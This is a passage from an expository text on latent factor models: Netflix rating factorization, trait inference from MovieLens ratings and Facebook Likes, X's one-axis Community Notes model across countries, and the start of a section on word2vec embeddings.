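The step size γ is small, here 0.1, and λ is 0.02. If Joe gives *Titanic* 3 stars, so that e = −0.5, his first number moves from −0.50 to −0.53 and the film's from 0.60 to 0.62. Their second numbers also move apart, and if the biases stay fixed, the new prediction is 3.46. The next person's rating of *Titanic* changes its list again. After many passes through the data, films that the same people like more than expected end up with similar lists. An alternative method fixes the film lists and solves for the user lists, then fixes the user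 lists and solves for the film lists, much as NOMINATE alternates between legislators and roll calls.

### Why the biases come first

The factor term could also represent the biases. A film bias is equivalent to an axis on which every user scores 1 and each film scores its bias. A model without separate bias terms would use its largest axes to represent the biases, because they vary so much.

MovieLens, another set of film ratings, contains a million ratings with a mean of 3.58 and a variance of 1.25. The average squared rating is therefore 3.58² + 1.25, or about 14.1, and an axis on which all users and all films score alike accounts for 12.8 of that, or 91%. Subtracting the mean removes this axis, but good films still get higher ratings and harsh critics still give lower ones. Koren built a model from these biases alone, letting them vary over time, and its RMSE was 0.9555, almost as good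 as Cinematch's. When he also took into account how many films a person had rated that day, the error fell to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's. Even so, these biases can't produce personal recommendations, because in their simplest form they rank the films in the same order for everybody.

Recommenders trained on clicks or views instead of star ratings have a similar problem. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, trained three kinds of recommender on three datasets and applied SVD to the predicted scores. In every case, the largest axis was nearly proportional to the number of people who had used each item, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 (1 means exactly proportional). This axis grew fastest during training, while many smaller ones were still far from their final size when training ended. Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment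 Estimates*, shows that the match can be weaker when popularity is less steeply concentrated in a few items than Lin and colleagues assumed.

Subtracting the biases from the ratings leaves taste. Rafalab's textbook chapter *Latent Factor Models* does this with MovieLens ratings and correlates the remainders. People who rate *The Godfather* higher than the biases predict also tend to rate its first sequel (a correlation of 0.84) and *Goodfellas* (0.49) higher than predicted, and the romantic comedy *Sleepless in Seattle* lower (−0.42). The axes are derived from correlations like these across thousands of films.

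### The axes in the Netflix data

Koren and colleagues plotted selected films on the first two axes of a factorization of the Netflix ratings. The first axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience (*Half Baked*, *Freddy vs. Jason*) to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads (*Sophie's Choice*, *Moonstruck*). The second ran from quirky, critically acclaimed independent films (*Punch-Drunk Love*, *I Heart Huckabees*) to formulaic mainstream ones (*Armageddon*, *Runaway Bride*). *The Wizard of Oz* was in the middle of both axes.

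Readers often confuse this plot with another in the same article. To explain factors, Koren and colleagues drew an invented map with one axis running from films for women to films for men and another from serious to escapist. An invented viewer called Gus, placed near *Dumb and Dumber*, would love that film and hate *The Color Purple*. Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009), in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, printed a similar map with "chick flicks" at one end and "guy movies" at the other. The authors chose these axes themselves rather than deriving them from data. Bell and colleagues add that real factors may not correspond to anything a person could name.

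The invented map treats seriousness and the sex of the audience as independent. In the real plot, the first axis combines both with the age of the audience. A film could be far toward one end because it is crude or because it appeals to teenagers or men, and the axis does not separate these reasons.

The rotation problem applies here too. The lowbrow, independent corner included *Kill Bill* and *Natural Born Killers*, and *The Sound of Music* was in the opposite corner. If both axes were rotated by 45 degrees, one would run from stylish violence to wholesome family entertainment, and few people would label it gender. In *Content-boosted Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Nguyen and Zhu (2012) confirmed with the contest's winners that the winning factorization, though often called SVD, did not force the axes to be perpendicular. An analyst therefore has to set the axes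 after training, for example by running a true SVD on the finished predictions.

Koren and colleagues call such axes the most important dimensions for predicting film preferences but don't report how much of the variation each explains. These axes were probably far less dominant than the first axis in Congress. Extra numbers per legislator soon stopped helping there, but the film models kept improving as the team added factors, up to 1,500 in the largest version. The third axis, for example, separated *Annie Hall* from *Citizen Kane*, which the first two could not do.

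Factor models capture broad tastes better than narrow ones. Bell and colleagues found that these models were poor at detecting strong links among a few closely related films, such as the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. A preference that affects only three of 17,770 films rarely gets its own axis.

### Whether the first axis is gender

The first axis describes films and the tastes of the people who rate them. Koren and colleagues linked it to men and women because they knew whom the films were made for. A woman who loves slasher films would score toward the "male" end. Some accounts don't correspond to one person because, as Koren notes, the household member who does the rating can change.

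To find out whether the axis tracks gender, a researcher would need to know the raters' gender. Netflix planned to release data on customers' gender, age, ZIP code and past rentals for a second contest. *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* (2009), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, warned that this combination was known to leave people identifiable. Netflix dropped the contest in the face of a class-action lawsuit and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, according to MediaPost's *Privacy Concerns Force Netflix To Shelve New Contest*.

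MovieLens records its users' gender and age, and researchers have used it to measure how much ratings reveal. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) trained classifiers on users who had disclosed their gender and applied them to others. The best classifier, a logistic regression on each person's ratings, was 80.2% accurate. *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019) repeated the experiment and got 76%, or 81% after rescaling the ratings. Always guessing "male" would be right 72% of the time, because 4,331 of the 6,040 users are men. The *BlurMe* classifier made about 30% fewer errors than this baseline.

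Much of the information about gender lies in which films people choose to rate. A classifier that used only the list of rated films, without the stars, reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the logistic regression (0.77 and 0.81 in the rerun). The basic Netflix model is fitted only to the stars and does not predict who rates what, so it leaves out a good part of what distinguishes men's records from women's.

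In *Recommending with an Agenda*, Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) built a classifier on matrix factorization. They gave each film two biases, one for each gender, alongside 20 ordinary factors. For a new user, the classifier predicts whichever gender makes the observed ratings more probable. They did the same for age, split into 18–35 and 36–65, and for political party among viewers who had rated 50 television shows. The table compares the classifier's AUC with that of a logistic regression on the same users' full ratings.

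| Ratings | Trait | Factor-based classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | Gender | 0.827 | 0.865 |
| MovieLens films | Age | 0.825 | 0.906 |
| Flixster films | Gender | 0.650 | 0.861 |
| Television shows | Gender | 0.683 | 0.756 |
| Television shows | Party | 0.748 | 0.778 |

Gender is clearly decodable from film ratings, but both classifiers needed labels, and neither was tested on the first axis alone. If decodability were a reason to name an axis after a trait, age would be a better choice than gender on MovieLens. A trait can also be decoded without a large axis. Bhagat and colleagues found that asking first about the films with the widest gap between men's and women's ratings was often nearly as good as a much more elaborate strategy. A few films can be enough to reveal a person's gender, just as the café question revealed who smoked in the imaginary town.

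Weinsberg and colleagues tried to hide users' gender by adding ratings to each user's record for films typical of the other gender. With 10% more ratings, a gender classifier's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 2.5%, while film predictions barely got worse. In the rerun, these predictions improved slightly. The experiment can't show how much film predictions depend on gender, because the added ratings made one classifier fail without removing gender from the data. Strucks and colleagues point out that a classifier that is wrong 97.5% of the time still reveals gender, since anyone who knew of the trick could reverse its answers. When they rescaled the ratings, the same trick lowered accuracy only from 81% to 70%.

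### Demographic information in newer recommenders

Later work looks for traits in a recommender's embeddings and output as well as in the ratings. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) explain in *RAID* that user embeddings can encode gender or political views even when the training data contain neither, because these traits are correlated with what people choose. An attacker can infer the traits with a classifier trained on users who have disclosed theirs, much as researchers have predicted traits from Facebook Likes. *RAID* defends against such attacks by pulling the embeddings of men and women toward a common distribution during training, so that a classifier can't tell them apart. The developer needs labels for the trait to do this, because the axes of the embeddings aren't labeled by trait.

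Recommendations reveal less about users' traits. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports attempts to infer MovieLens users' traits from the films a system recommends to them. The best accuracy for gender was 76.4%, only about four percentage points above always guessing "male". The best accuracy was 46.5% for age in seven bands, compared with 14% for random guessing, and 21.4% for occupation in 21 categories, compared with 5%.

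## Facebook Likes

Netflix's customers were anonymous, so nobody could compare the axes in their ratings with facts about the raters. Facebook data allowed this comparison because thousands of users had taken psychological tests through an application called myPersonality and shared their profiles with it. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used these data to measure how much a person's Likes reveal. A Like was a click that publicly tied a user to a page, which could be for a band, a brand, a politician or a joke.

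### From Likes to traits

The table had a row for each of 58,466 volunteers in the United States and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 otherwise. People had about 170 Likes on average, with a median of 68. SVD reduced each row to 100 numbers, the person's scores on the 100 largest components. This step did not use data on personality, age or the other traits.

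They came in at the next one, a regression on the scores that works like a linear probe:

predicted age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the person's scores, and α and the weights β are fitted. For traits with two categories, logistic regression turns a similar sum into a probability. To test the predictions, Kosinski and colleagues split the users into ten groups and predicted the traits of users in each group with a regression fitted on the other nine.

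The personality scores covered the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The table gives AUCs for two-category traits and correlations between predicted and actual values for numeric traits.

| Trait | Source of the label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | Profile picture, judged by eye | AUC 0.95 |
| Gender | Profile | AUC 0.93 |
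| Gay or heterosexual (men) | "Interested in" field of profile | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Profile | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Profile | AUC 0.82 |
| Gay or heterosexual (women) | "Interested in" field of profile | AUC 0.75 |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, cigarettes or drugs | Profile; online survey | AUC 0.65–0.73 |
| Parents stayed together until user was 21 | Online survey | AUC 0.60 |
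| Age | Profile | r = 0.75 |
| Openness | 20-item questionnaire | r = 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 20-item questionnaire | r = 0.40 |
| Intelligence | Raven's matrices, a test of visual patterns | r = 0.39 |
| Other personality traits; satisfaction with life | Questionnaires | r = 0.17–0.30 |

Few of these predictions relied on Likes that explicitly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labeled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the regression had to use weaker evidence, such as Likes of popular pages like "Britney Spears". Likes of "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries" were among the best predictors of high intelligence, though neither has an obvious connection to it.

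### What the percentages mean

According to the article's abstract, the model correctly distinguishes gay from heterosexual men "in 88% of cases". The figure is an AUC, so each case is a pair of one gay and one heterosexual man. Picking out the gay man in such a pair is easier than deciding whether a particular man is gay, because most men aren't.

Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labeled gay. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.88 a cutoff can classify about 80% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 men, this cutoff would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 194 of the 957 heterosexual men, so only 15% of the flagged men would be gay.

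The labels also limit who the results apply to. A man counted as gay if his profile listed an interest only in men, so that result describes men who were open about being gay on Facebook. The figure for race describes people whose race an observer felt able to judge from a photograph.

The correlations can be converted into a measure roughly comparable to the AUCs, which is the probability that the model puts a random pair of people in the right order. If predicted and actual values both follow bell curves, this probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π for a correlation r. It is 77% for age, 64% for openness, and about 55% for the most weakly predicted traits. Some of these pairs barely differ, so they are harder to order than the pairs of one man and one woman in the AUC for gender, but age and openness can be compared fairly with each other. Knowing someone's Likes reduces the typical error in guessing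 their age from 10 years to about 6.6, while the typical error for openness shrinks by only a tenth.

### Openness and its questionnaire

Openness was the personality trait that the model predicted best. Its predictions from Likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43. When the same people took the questionnaire twice, their openness scores correlated at only 0.50. Kosinski and colleagues therefore conclude that, for openness, Likes are "roughly as informative" as the test score itself.

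Comparing 0.43 with 0.50 slightly overstates how close the Likes come to the questionnaire. Suppose each questionnaire score is a stable trait plus random error. If two scores correlate at 0.50, each correlates with the trait at √0.50, or 0.71. The prediction's correlation with the trait is then 0.43 / 0.71, or 0.61. On these assumptions, the questionnaire captures 50% of the variation in the trait and the Likes capture 37%. That is still impressive for data that nobody collected as a personality test, but the results are close largely because the questionnaire was weak, with only 20 items for all five traits.

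The personality test also asks about some of the same things that people like on Facebook. Idani (2017), in *Assessment of individual differences in online social networks using machine learning*, points out that voting preferences and interest in art or philosophy are part of the personality assessment. Someone who agrees that art matters to them has probably liked pages about art, so the model is partly predicting one statement of a person's tastes from another. Openness may be the most predictable trait because its questions are closest to the content of Facebook pages.

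### What single components track

These results show that the traits can be decoded, but not that any of them is a dominant axis, since the regression could give no weight to the largest component and rely on the ninetieth.

The study shows somewhat more than the fact that traits can be decoded from the raw Likes. SVD kept only the 100 largest components, without regard to any trait, so the regressions could use only the information in those components. For sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, which had fewer labeled users, the study kept only 30. Sexual orientation among men was therefore clearly detectable in the 30 largest components of a table with 55,814 columns, though any of the 30 might carry it.

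Learning which axes carry which traits requires correlating each axis with each trait. *Mining Big Data to Extract Patterns and Predict Real-Life Outcomes* (Kosinski, Wang and colleagues, 2016), a tutorial on SVD, provides public data for this from about 110,000 users. Analysts usually trim the data set to the 19,742 users with at least 50 Likes and the 8,523 pages liked by at least 150 users.

The web agency Liip's blog post *the facebook scandal or how to predict psychological traits from facebook likes* examines the largest axes most directly. It computes the first five components of the trimmed table and correlates each with the users' traits. Scores on the first component fall with age, and scores on the third rise noticeably with openness. Most of the other correlations are low, including those for agreeableness.

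The correlation between age and the first component probably means that older users had liked fewer of the popular pages. The code does not subtract averages before the SVD, and the table contains only zeros and ones, so the first axis gives no page a negative weight and can't contrast one kind of taste with another. A person's score on it is a weighted count of their Likes, in which popular pages weigh most, much like the popularity axis that Lin and colleagues found in recommenders. The third component can contrast tastes, so it is better evidence that a personality trait can line up with one of the larger axes. It correlates with openness, but education or political outlook might describe it equally well.

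A second analysis of the same sample, *Applying Deep Machine Learning for psycho-demographic profiling of Internet users* (Omelianenko, 2017), rotated 50 components with Varimax and then correlated each with the users' traits. Age, gender and political views correlated with the most components, which suggests that each of these traits is spread over many axes rather than confined to one. The rotation mixes large and small components, so the result doesn't show whether these traits align with the largest axes.

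Idani's results are consistent with this. Using the Likes of 40,000 Americans, Idani predicted gender from 10, 50, 100, 250 and 500 SVD components and needed 500 to reach the best accuracy. A method that used gender labels to select and combine Likes reached that accuracy with 100 features. Idani attributes the difference to SVD keeping whatever varies most, whether or not it relates to gender. The size of the difference may be partly due to the decision trees used for prediction, since trees split on one component at a time and are poor at combining many weak signals. Omelianenko reached an AUC of 0.94 for gender using plain logistic regression on 50 rotated components, although only among users with at least 50 Likes.

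In these analyses, then, the Likes have no axis comparable to the first one in Congress. One reason is that Facebook pages cover everything from football to fast food, and no single division among people recurs across most of them. One does recur when the pages are restricted to politics. *Using Facebook data to predict the 2016 U.S. presidential election* counts the people who liked posts on both pages in a pair of political pages between January 2015 and the day before the election. Of the 2.2 million who liked a post on Donald Trump's page, 48% also liked one on the Fox News page, and 1.5% liked one on Hillary Clinton's. Reducing a table of such overlaps to one dimension gives a scale of ideology, because the researchers chose pages that divide people by ideology.

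Political leaning can also dominate particular axes of a recommender. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* measures how strongly each trait determines users' positions on each axis of a trained system. Left–right position strongly influenced two axes (0.94 and 0.59 on the study's measure), while age and gender had little influence on most axes. The experiment is semi-synthetic, so the pattern may be clearer than it would be among real users.

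### Other digital traces

Later studies applied the same approach to posts, profile details and smartphone records. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) summarizes two meta-analyses of personality prediction from such data. In the first, by Azucar and colleagues, the average correlations were 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness, but the differences between traits were too small to be reliable. In the second, published by Marengo and Montag in 2020, the average correlation was about 0.3, and extraversion was again highest (0.39) and agreeableness lowest (0.28). In both, adding demographic information improved predictions for at least some traits.

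These averages agree well with the 2013 results, though openness no longer stands out. Panfilova and Turdakov also list individual studies with far higher figures, including one that classified openness with 94% accuracy. These figures are hard to reconcile with the averages, and they mean little without knowing the share of people in each category.

*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) is the largest survey of demographic prediction, covering 327 studies of 14 attributes. Gender appears in 241 of them, and predictions of it are often at least 80% accurate. Most of these studies used people's language, and 105 came from a single series of contests, so the literature is less varied than its size suggests. Accuracy also depends on which language people use. One group of researchers predicted the gender of Twitter users with 87% accuracy from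 Turkish tweets and 63% from Japanese ones.

Income is harder to infer. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* built one model on Likes, another on the words and phrases in status updates, and a third on both. The highest correlation between predicted and actual income was 0.43, the same as for openness in the 2013 study.

### Why demographic traits come out more strongly

Measurement error explains part of the difference between age and personality. Users know how old they are, whereas a short questionnaire measures extraversion with a lot of noise, which no model can predict. But error does not explain the whole difference. In the 2013 study, the correlations for personality traits other than openness were about half of each questionnaire's retest correlation. If the retest correlation is ρ, the correction used above for openness gives (ρ/2) / √ρ, or √ρ/2, which cannot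 exceed 0.5 because ρ cannot exceed 1. The corrected correlation for openness, 0.61, is also below the 0.75 for age.

The rest probably depends on how many choices a trait affects. Age and gender influence taste in music, television, games, clothes and much else, so a model can add up hundreds of weak hints. This would also explain why Omelianenko found them on so many components. The result for parents' separation supports this explanation. Whether a person's parents split up is a plain fact that most people can report without error, yet its AUC was only 0.60, presumably because it influences few of the pages they like. (With 766 users, the estimate is rough.)

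Another disadvantage of personality is that people with different traits can like the same page for different reasons. Idani gives the example of three imaginary fans of FC Barcelona's page. Bob likes it because he is organized and wants the scores delivered to his feed. Jason doesn't care about football but wants his friends to think he does. Carlos wants to know when tickets for matches and parties go on sale. They might score quite differently on conscientiousness, neuroticism and extraversion, but each like is recorded as the same 1 in the table. A linear regression gives that 1 the same weight for all three, so it can distinguish them only by their other likes.

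## Ratings of Community Notes on X

Community Notes is the system through which users of X, formerly Twitter, correct one another's posts or add context to them. It began in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". All raters therefore answer the same question, whereas people can have many motives for a Facebook Like. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. To work out who usually disagrees, X fits a matrix factorization with a single axis to the ratings.

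### A recommender in reverse

The pilot at first selected notes that at least 84% of their raters found helpful, a rule that a group of like-minded raters could satisfy on its own. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it. With "helpful" coded as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, the rating that rater u gives to note n is predicted by

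predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

This is the Netflix model with one factor. The baseline μ corresponds to the average, the rater term i_u and the note term i_n correspond to the biases, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on the axis. X uses the model for the opposite purpose, estimating the product of the positions in order to set it aside and publishing notes according to i_n. A note qualifies if i_n is at least 0.40, and X labels it "not helpful" if i_n is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

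Two invented notes show the effect. Suppose five raters have a position of −1 and five have a position of +1. None is unusually lenient or harsh, and the baseline is 0.4. One note disputes a politician's claim about crime, and only the raters at +1 find it helpful. The other points out that a photograph is ten years old, and all ten raters find it helpful. With the raters' positions held fixed, the best-fitting values are as follows.

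| Note | Note term | Note position | Predicted rating at −1 | Predicted rating at +1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime claim | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Needs more ratings |
| Old photograph | 0.59 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Published |

The fit depends heavily on the penalties for large values, which have a weight of 0.15 on the baseline, rater and note terms but only 0.03 on positions. Suppose ten people at +1 had rated the note about crime, all favorably, and nobody at −1 had seen it. Either a high note term or a position near the raters' own could account for these ratings. Because positions are penalized less, the fit gives the note a term of 0.10 and a position of 0.50, the same values as when the people at −1 rejected it. With equal penalties, the note term would be 0.30.

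Wojcik and colleagues chose the unequal penalties because they thought publishing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. The penalties enlarge the axis by making the positions explain as much of the ratings as they can before the other terms explain the rest, so some of the axis's size comes from this design decision. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses the same weights and thresholds to reproduce the core model.

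### One axis without a name

This model has no labels for "left" or "right". In the interview *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain that the disagreement it detects is "not explicitly defined based on any political axis" and comes only from rating histories. The model doesn't use the identity of the person who wrote the post or the note. Which end of the axis counts as positive is arbitrary, as Goyal, Arora and Goel point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026). Because the model has only one axis and a penalty fixes its scale, this choice of sign is all that remains of the rotation problem.

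The designers chose the number of axes. After filtering, they had only 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters, and most notes had ten ratings or fewer. Adding a second factor reduced the error on held-out ratings from 0.076 to 0.073, but it made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. Wojcik and colleagues kept one factor to avoid overfitting and expected to add more as the program grew. The program is now much larger, but *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes the same one-factor limit and gives the same reason for it.

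A model with only one axis will have a dominant one, but which division among people it represents depends on the ratings. Wojcik and colleagues had some early evidence that this division was related to party. They surveyed Twitter users outside the pilot and compared notes chosen by matrix factorization with notes chosen by simpler rules. Democrats found the notes chosen by matrix factorization about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten. Choosing notes that raters across the unnamed axis agreed on therefore led to somewhat broader agreement across American parties.

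### Checking the axis against follower networks

After X extended the program to other countries, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran a much larger test in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025). They refitted the core model to all the public data up to March 2025, about 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. The resulting note terms were good at distinguishing notes X had published from those it had not, with an AUC of 0.92.

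Contributors are anonymous, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not look up a rater's politics. They looked instead at the people whose posts received notes, and estimated those people's politics from the members of parliament they followed on X. The method comes from the political scientist Pablo Barberá. It treats following a politician much as NOMINATE treats a vote, as a choice that becomes more likely when the politician is close to one's own ideal point:

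P(i follows j) = logistic(α_i + β_j − γd²)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The term α_i is larger for people who follow many accounts, β_j is larger for popular politicians, d is the distance between the two ideal points, and γ sets how much distance matters. If α_i and β_j add to 0 and γ is 1, someone has a 44% chance of following a politician at a distance of 0.5 and a 2% chance of following one at a distance of 2.

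Bouchaud and Ramaciotti approximated these positions by applying correspondence analysis, a relative of SVD, to a table of followers and politicians. They used only accounts that followed at least three members of parliament and had at least 25 followers. The first axis is the division that best explains whom people follow in a given country, and it also has no label. To label directions in the space, they used the Global Party Survey, in which experts rate political parties. They matched the average position of each party's politicians to the party's ratings, which gave every account a left-right score and a score for hostility to elites and institutions. Thirteen countries had enough accounts for a comparison.

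In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had negative positions, and 94.6% of the notes on posts by Democratic members had positive ones. Notes that correct Republicans tend to have negative positions because left-leaning raters, who are at the negative end, tend to approve of them. In a separate check of 109 American news outlets cited in notes, a media-rating company's political bias score for each outlet correlated at 0.74 with the average position of the contributors who cited it.

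The table extends the comparison to other countries. Each AUC measures how well a post author's position on a scale predicts whether the notes on their posts fall mostly on the positive or negative side.

| Country | Main division in follower network | Left–right | Attitude to elites | Left–right and elites together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| United Kingdom | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.793 |
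| Japan | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.715 | 0.757 |
| France | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.816 |
| Brazil | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.552 | 0.767 |
| Argentina | 0.863 | 0.682 | 0.860 | 0.863 |

The American figure is much lower than the 95% for members of Congress might suggest, probably because ordinary accounts are less partisan than politicians and receive notes on many subjects besides politics. It is also the same for every scale, presumably because accounts are matched to only two major parties and so fall in the same order on every survey question. These data therefore can't separate left–right politics from attitudes to elites.

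Bouchaud and Ramaciotti single out Japan and Brazil as countries where the axis mixes left–right position with attitudes to elites. The AUCs support this better for Brazil than for Japan. Adding attitudes to elites to left–right position raises the AUC in Brazil, and also in France, but makes no difference in Japan. Brazil's follower network also predicts the notes better than both survey scales combined, so the axis there probably reflects something that neither scale measures.

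### Where the main division is not left against right

In Argentina, the clearest case, an account's attitude to elites predicts very well which side its notes fall on, while its left–right score predicts this rather poorly. The equation is the same as in the United States, but the ratings reflect different disputes. The pattern is weaker in Israel, where the AUC is 0.624 for left–right and 0.719 for attitudes to elites. If the contributors in some country argued mainly about religion or regional independence, the same model would presumably order them by their views on that issue.

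In Poland, the axis separates two real camps, but calling it "left–right" would mislead some readers about what divides them. The survey's left–right scale is mostly about economics, and the Law and Justice party, which Poles regard as right-wing, supports several economically left-wing policies. Polish users who describe themselves as right-wing therefore end up at the "left" end of the scale. The scale still predicts the side of a note with an AUC of 0.838, because AUC here depends on how well the groups separate, not on which one scores higher.

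X's core model fits all countries together, and the positive end of its axis corresponds to the same side in all thirteen countries Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied. They attribute this to people who rate notes from more than one country. Almost 60% of those who had rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one, although only 7% of those who had rated an American note had rated a Japanese one. These raters link the countries, much as members who serve in several Congresses link the scales of DW-NOMINATE. American notes are the most numerous, so they probably strongly influence the common direction, but contributors in Argentina can still take positions that reflect Argentine disputes.

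The comparison covers only politically engaged users, those who follow several politicians, and only posts that still existed in 2025. By then, authors had deleted a third of the posts on which X displayed a note. Neither limitation seems likely to create a political axis. One was likely anyway, because political posts attracted 77% of all ratings. As with the political Facebook pages, people had already narrowed the table to things that divide them politically.

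### A second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one dimension is enough by fitting the core model with different numbers of axes and measuring the error on held-out ratings. The first axis removed about 33% of the squared error that remained after the baseline, rater and note terms. A second removed a further 8%, and a third only 0.3%. The gains shrink almost as quickly as in Congress, and much faster than in film ratings.

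They also shuffled the ratings at random. The two-axis model then predicted nothing, yet its two axes still had equal shares of the variance. In the real data, with 212.9 million ratings, the shares were 57% and 43%. The improvement in predicting unseen ratings is much better evidence of a second division than these shares, which would be no evidence on their own.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left–right and the second as trust in institutions. Notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lie farthest out on the second axis. Notes about immigration, the most divisive on the first axis, lie close to the midpoint of the second. To check that the second axis describes people and not just topics, they estimated raters' positions without COVID-19 or Ukraine notes, then used those positions to predict ratings of such notes. The second axis improved the predictions more than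 the first did. This is strong evidence for a second lasting difference among raters, though it remains uncertain whether that difference is trust in institutions. The second axis from this test correlated weakly, and about equally, with both axes of the full model, so it may not be quite the same as the full model's second axis.

A single axis has to combine both differences into one number, which would explain why Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that it partly reflected attitudes to elites. It also hides information about particular notes. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters on the first axis, X had published 71.5% of those that also united raters on the second, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. The one-axis model treats these divisive notes as notes that few people find very helpful.

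Adding a second axis would not by itself get these notes published, because their note terms are also low in the two-axis model. X would have to decide whether to require agreement across both axes, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be looser.

### Divisive subjects rarely qualify

By March 2025, 12% of the notes that called a post misleading had qualified for display, raters on both sides had rejected another 3%, and the rest were undecided. The rate varied by subject. In the United States, 39% of notes about scams qualified, compared with 11.7% of those about Russia and Ukraine, 6.0% of those about national politics and 5.5% of those about Israel and the Palestinians. In the weeks around the 2024 presidential election, 6.9% of election notes qualified, compared with 14.7% of all American notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that election notes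 also qualified less often around elections in Britain, France and Germany, though the gaps were smaller.

They argue that this follows from the design. If ratings of a note depend on the rater's position, the note's fitted position accounts for them and its note term stays low, even if the note is accurate. The more a subject divides people along the main line of a country's politics, the fewer notes about it can qualify. The platform also influences how many qualify, because it made an arbitrary choice to penalize note terms five times as heavily as positions.

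Baxter and colleagues defend the outcome. They argue that a correct note will not inform the half of its readers who consider it biased, and that displaying it may reduce trust in all other notes. They add that notes do appear on bitterly contested subjects when the point is concrete, for example that a video of a bombing is two years old.

The publication rates don't settle this dispute, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the withheld notes were true. Notes on elections may more often be opinion. But only 21.3% of American notes that cited professional fact-checkers qualified for display. That rate is above average, but it is still so low that poor quality seems unlikely to explain all the withheld notes.

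### Proposals to change the model

Andreou and Sirivianos want X to allow more than one axis, while Goyal and colleagues would keep one axis and change the note term. The current model gives every rater the same influence on a note's score after accounting for positions. Goyal and colleagues multiply the note term by a number for each rater, which is high if the rater's judgments track the quality of notes as estimated from everyone's ratings. On heavily rated notes from the months before the 2024 election, their model needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy.

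They argue for a single axis partly because one dimension accounts for most votes in Congress, and partly because the data are sparse, since a typical rater has seen fewer than 1% of the notes. The comparison with Congress is weak support because Community Notes contributors have no party leaders to choose what they vote on or press them to vote together. Sparse data is a more serious concern, but the second axis did improve predictions of unseen ratings. The proposal itself depends little on this choice, since it also worked when Goyal and colleagues allowed two axes.

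*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how X rewards contributors. Since September 2022, the right to write notes has depended on rating other notes in line with their eventual outcome. After the change, the average distance from the middle of the axis fell from 0.52 to 0.41 among raters on the side with fewer people, though the margins of error are wide. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and those implied by their positions fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers take this as a sign that people had begun to rate strategically. They propose giving more weight to raters whose departures from the model's predictions are small and steady, whether or not they agree with the majority.

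People may try to game any rating model that is published, and *Gaming Consensus* reports that X has added protections against coordinated raters. Even without coordination, a person's position on this axis estimates how they rate under X's rules, and their ratings can differ from their beliefs.

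## Word embeddings and the axis from good to bad

Ordinary text can also be turned into a table, with words in place of voters. Each row is a word, each column is a word that might appear near it, and each cell is the number of times the two occur together. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec, a program that processes billions of words of text and gives each distinct word an embedding, which is a list of typically a few hundred numbers. It is trained only to predict which words appear near which others. Researchers have since found directions in such embeddings that run from male to female, from rich to poor and from good to bad.

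### Predicting a word's neighbors

The most studied version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, learns to tell real neighbors from fake ones. The program moves through the text and pairs each word with the words a few places before and after it. For every real pair it also makes k fake pairs, drawing the neighbors at random in proportion to how common they are. Each word w has a list of numbers, and each neighbor c has another. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as

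P(real) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · c))

Training raises the dot product w · c for real pairs and lowers it for fake ones.

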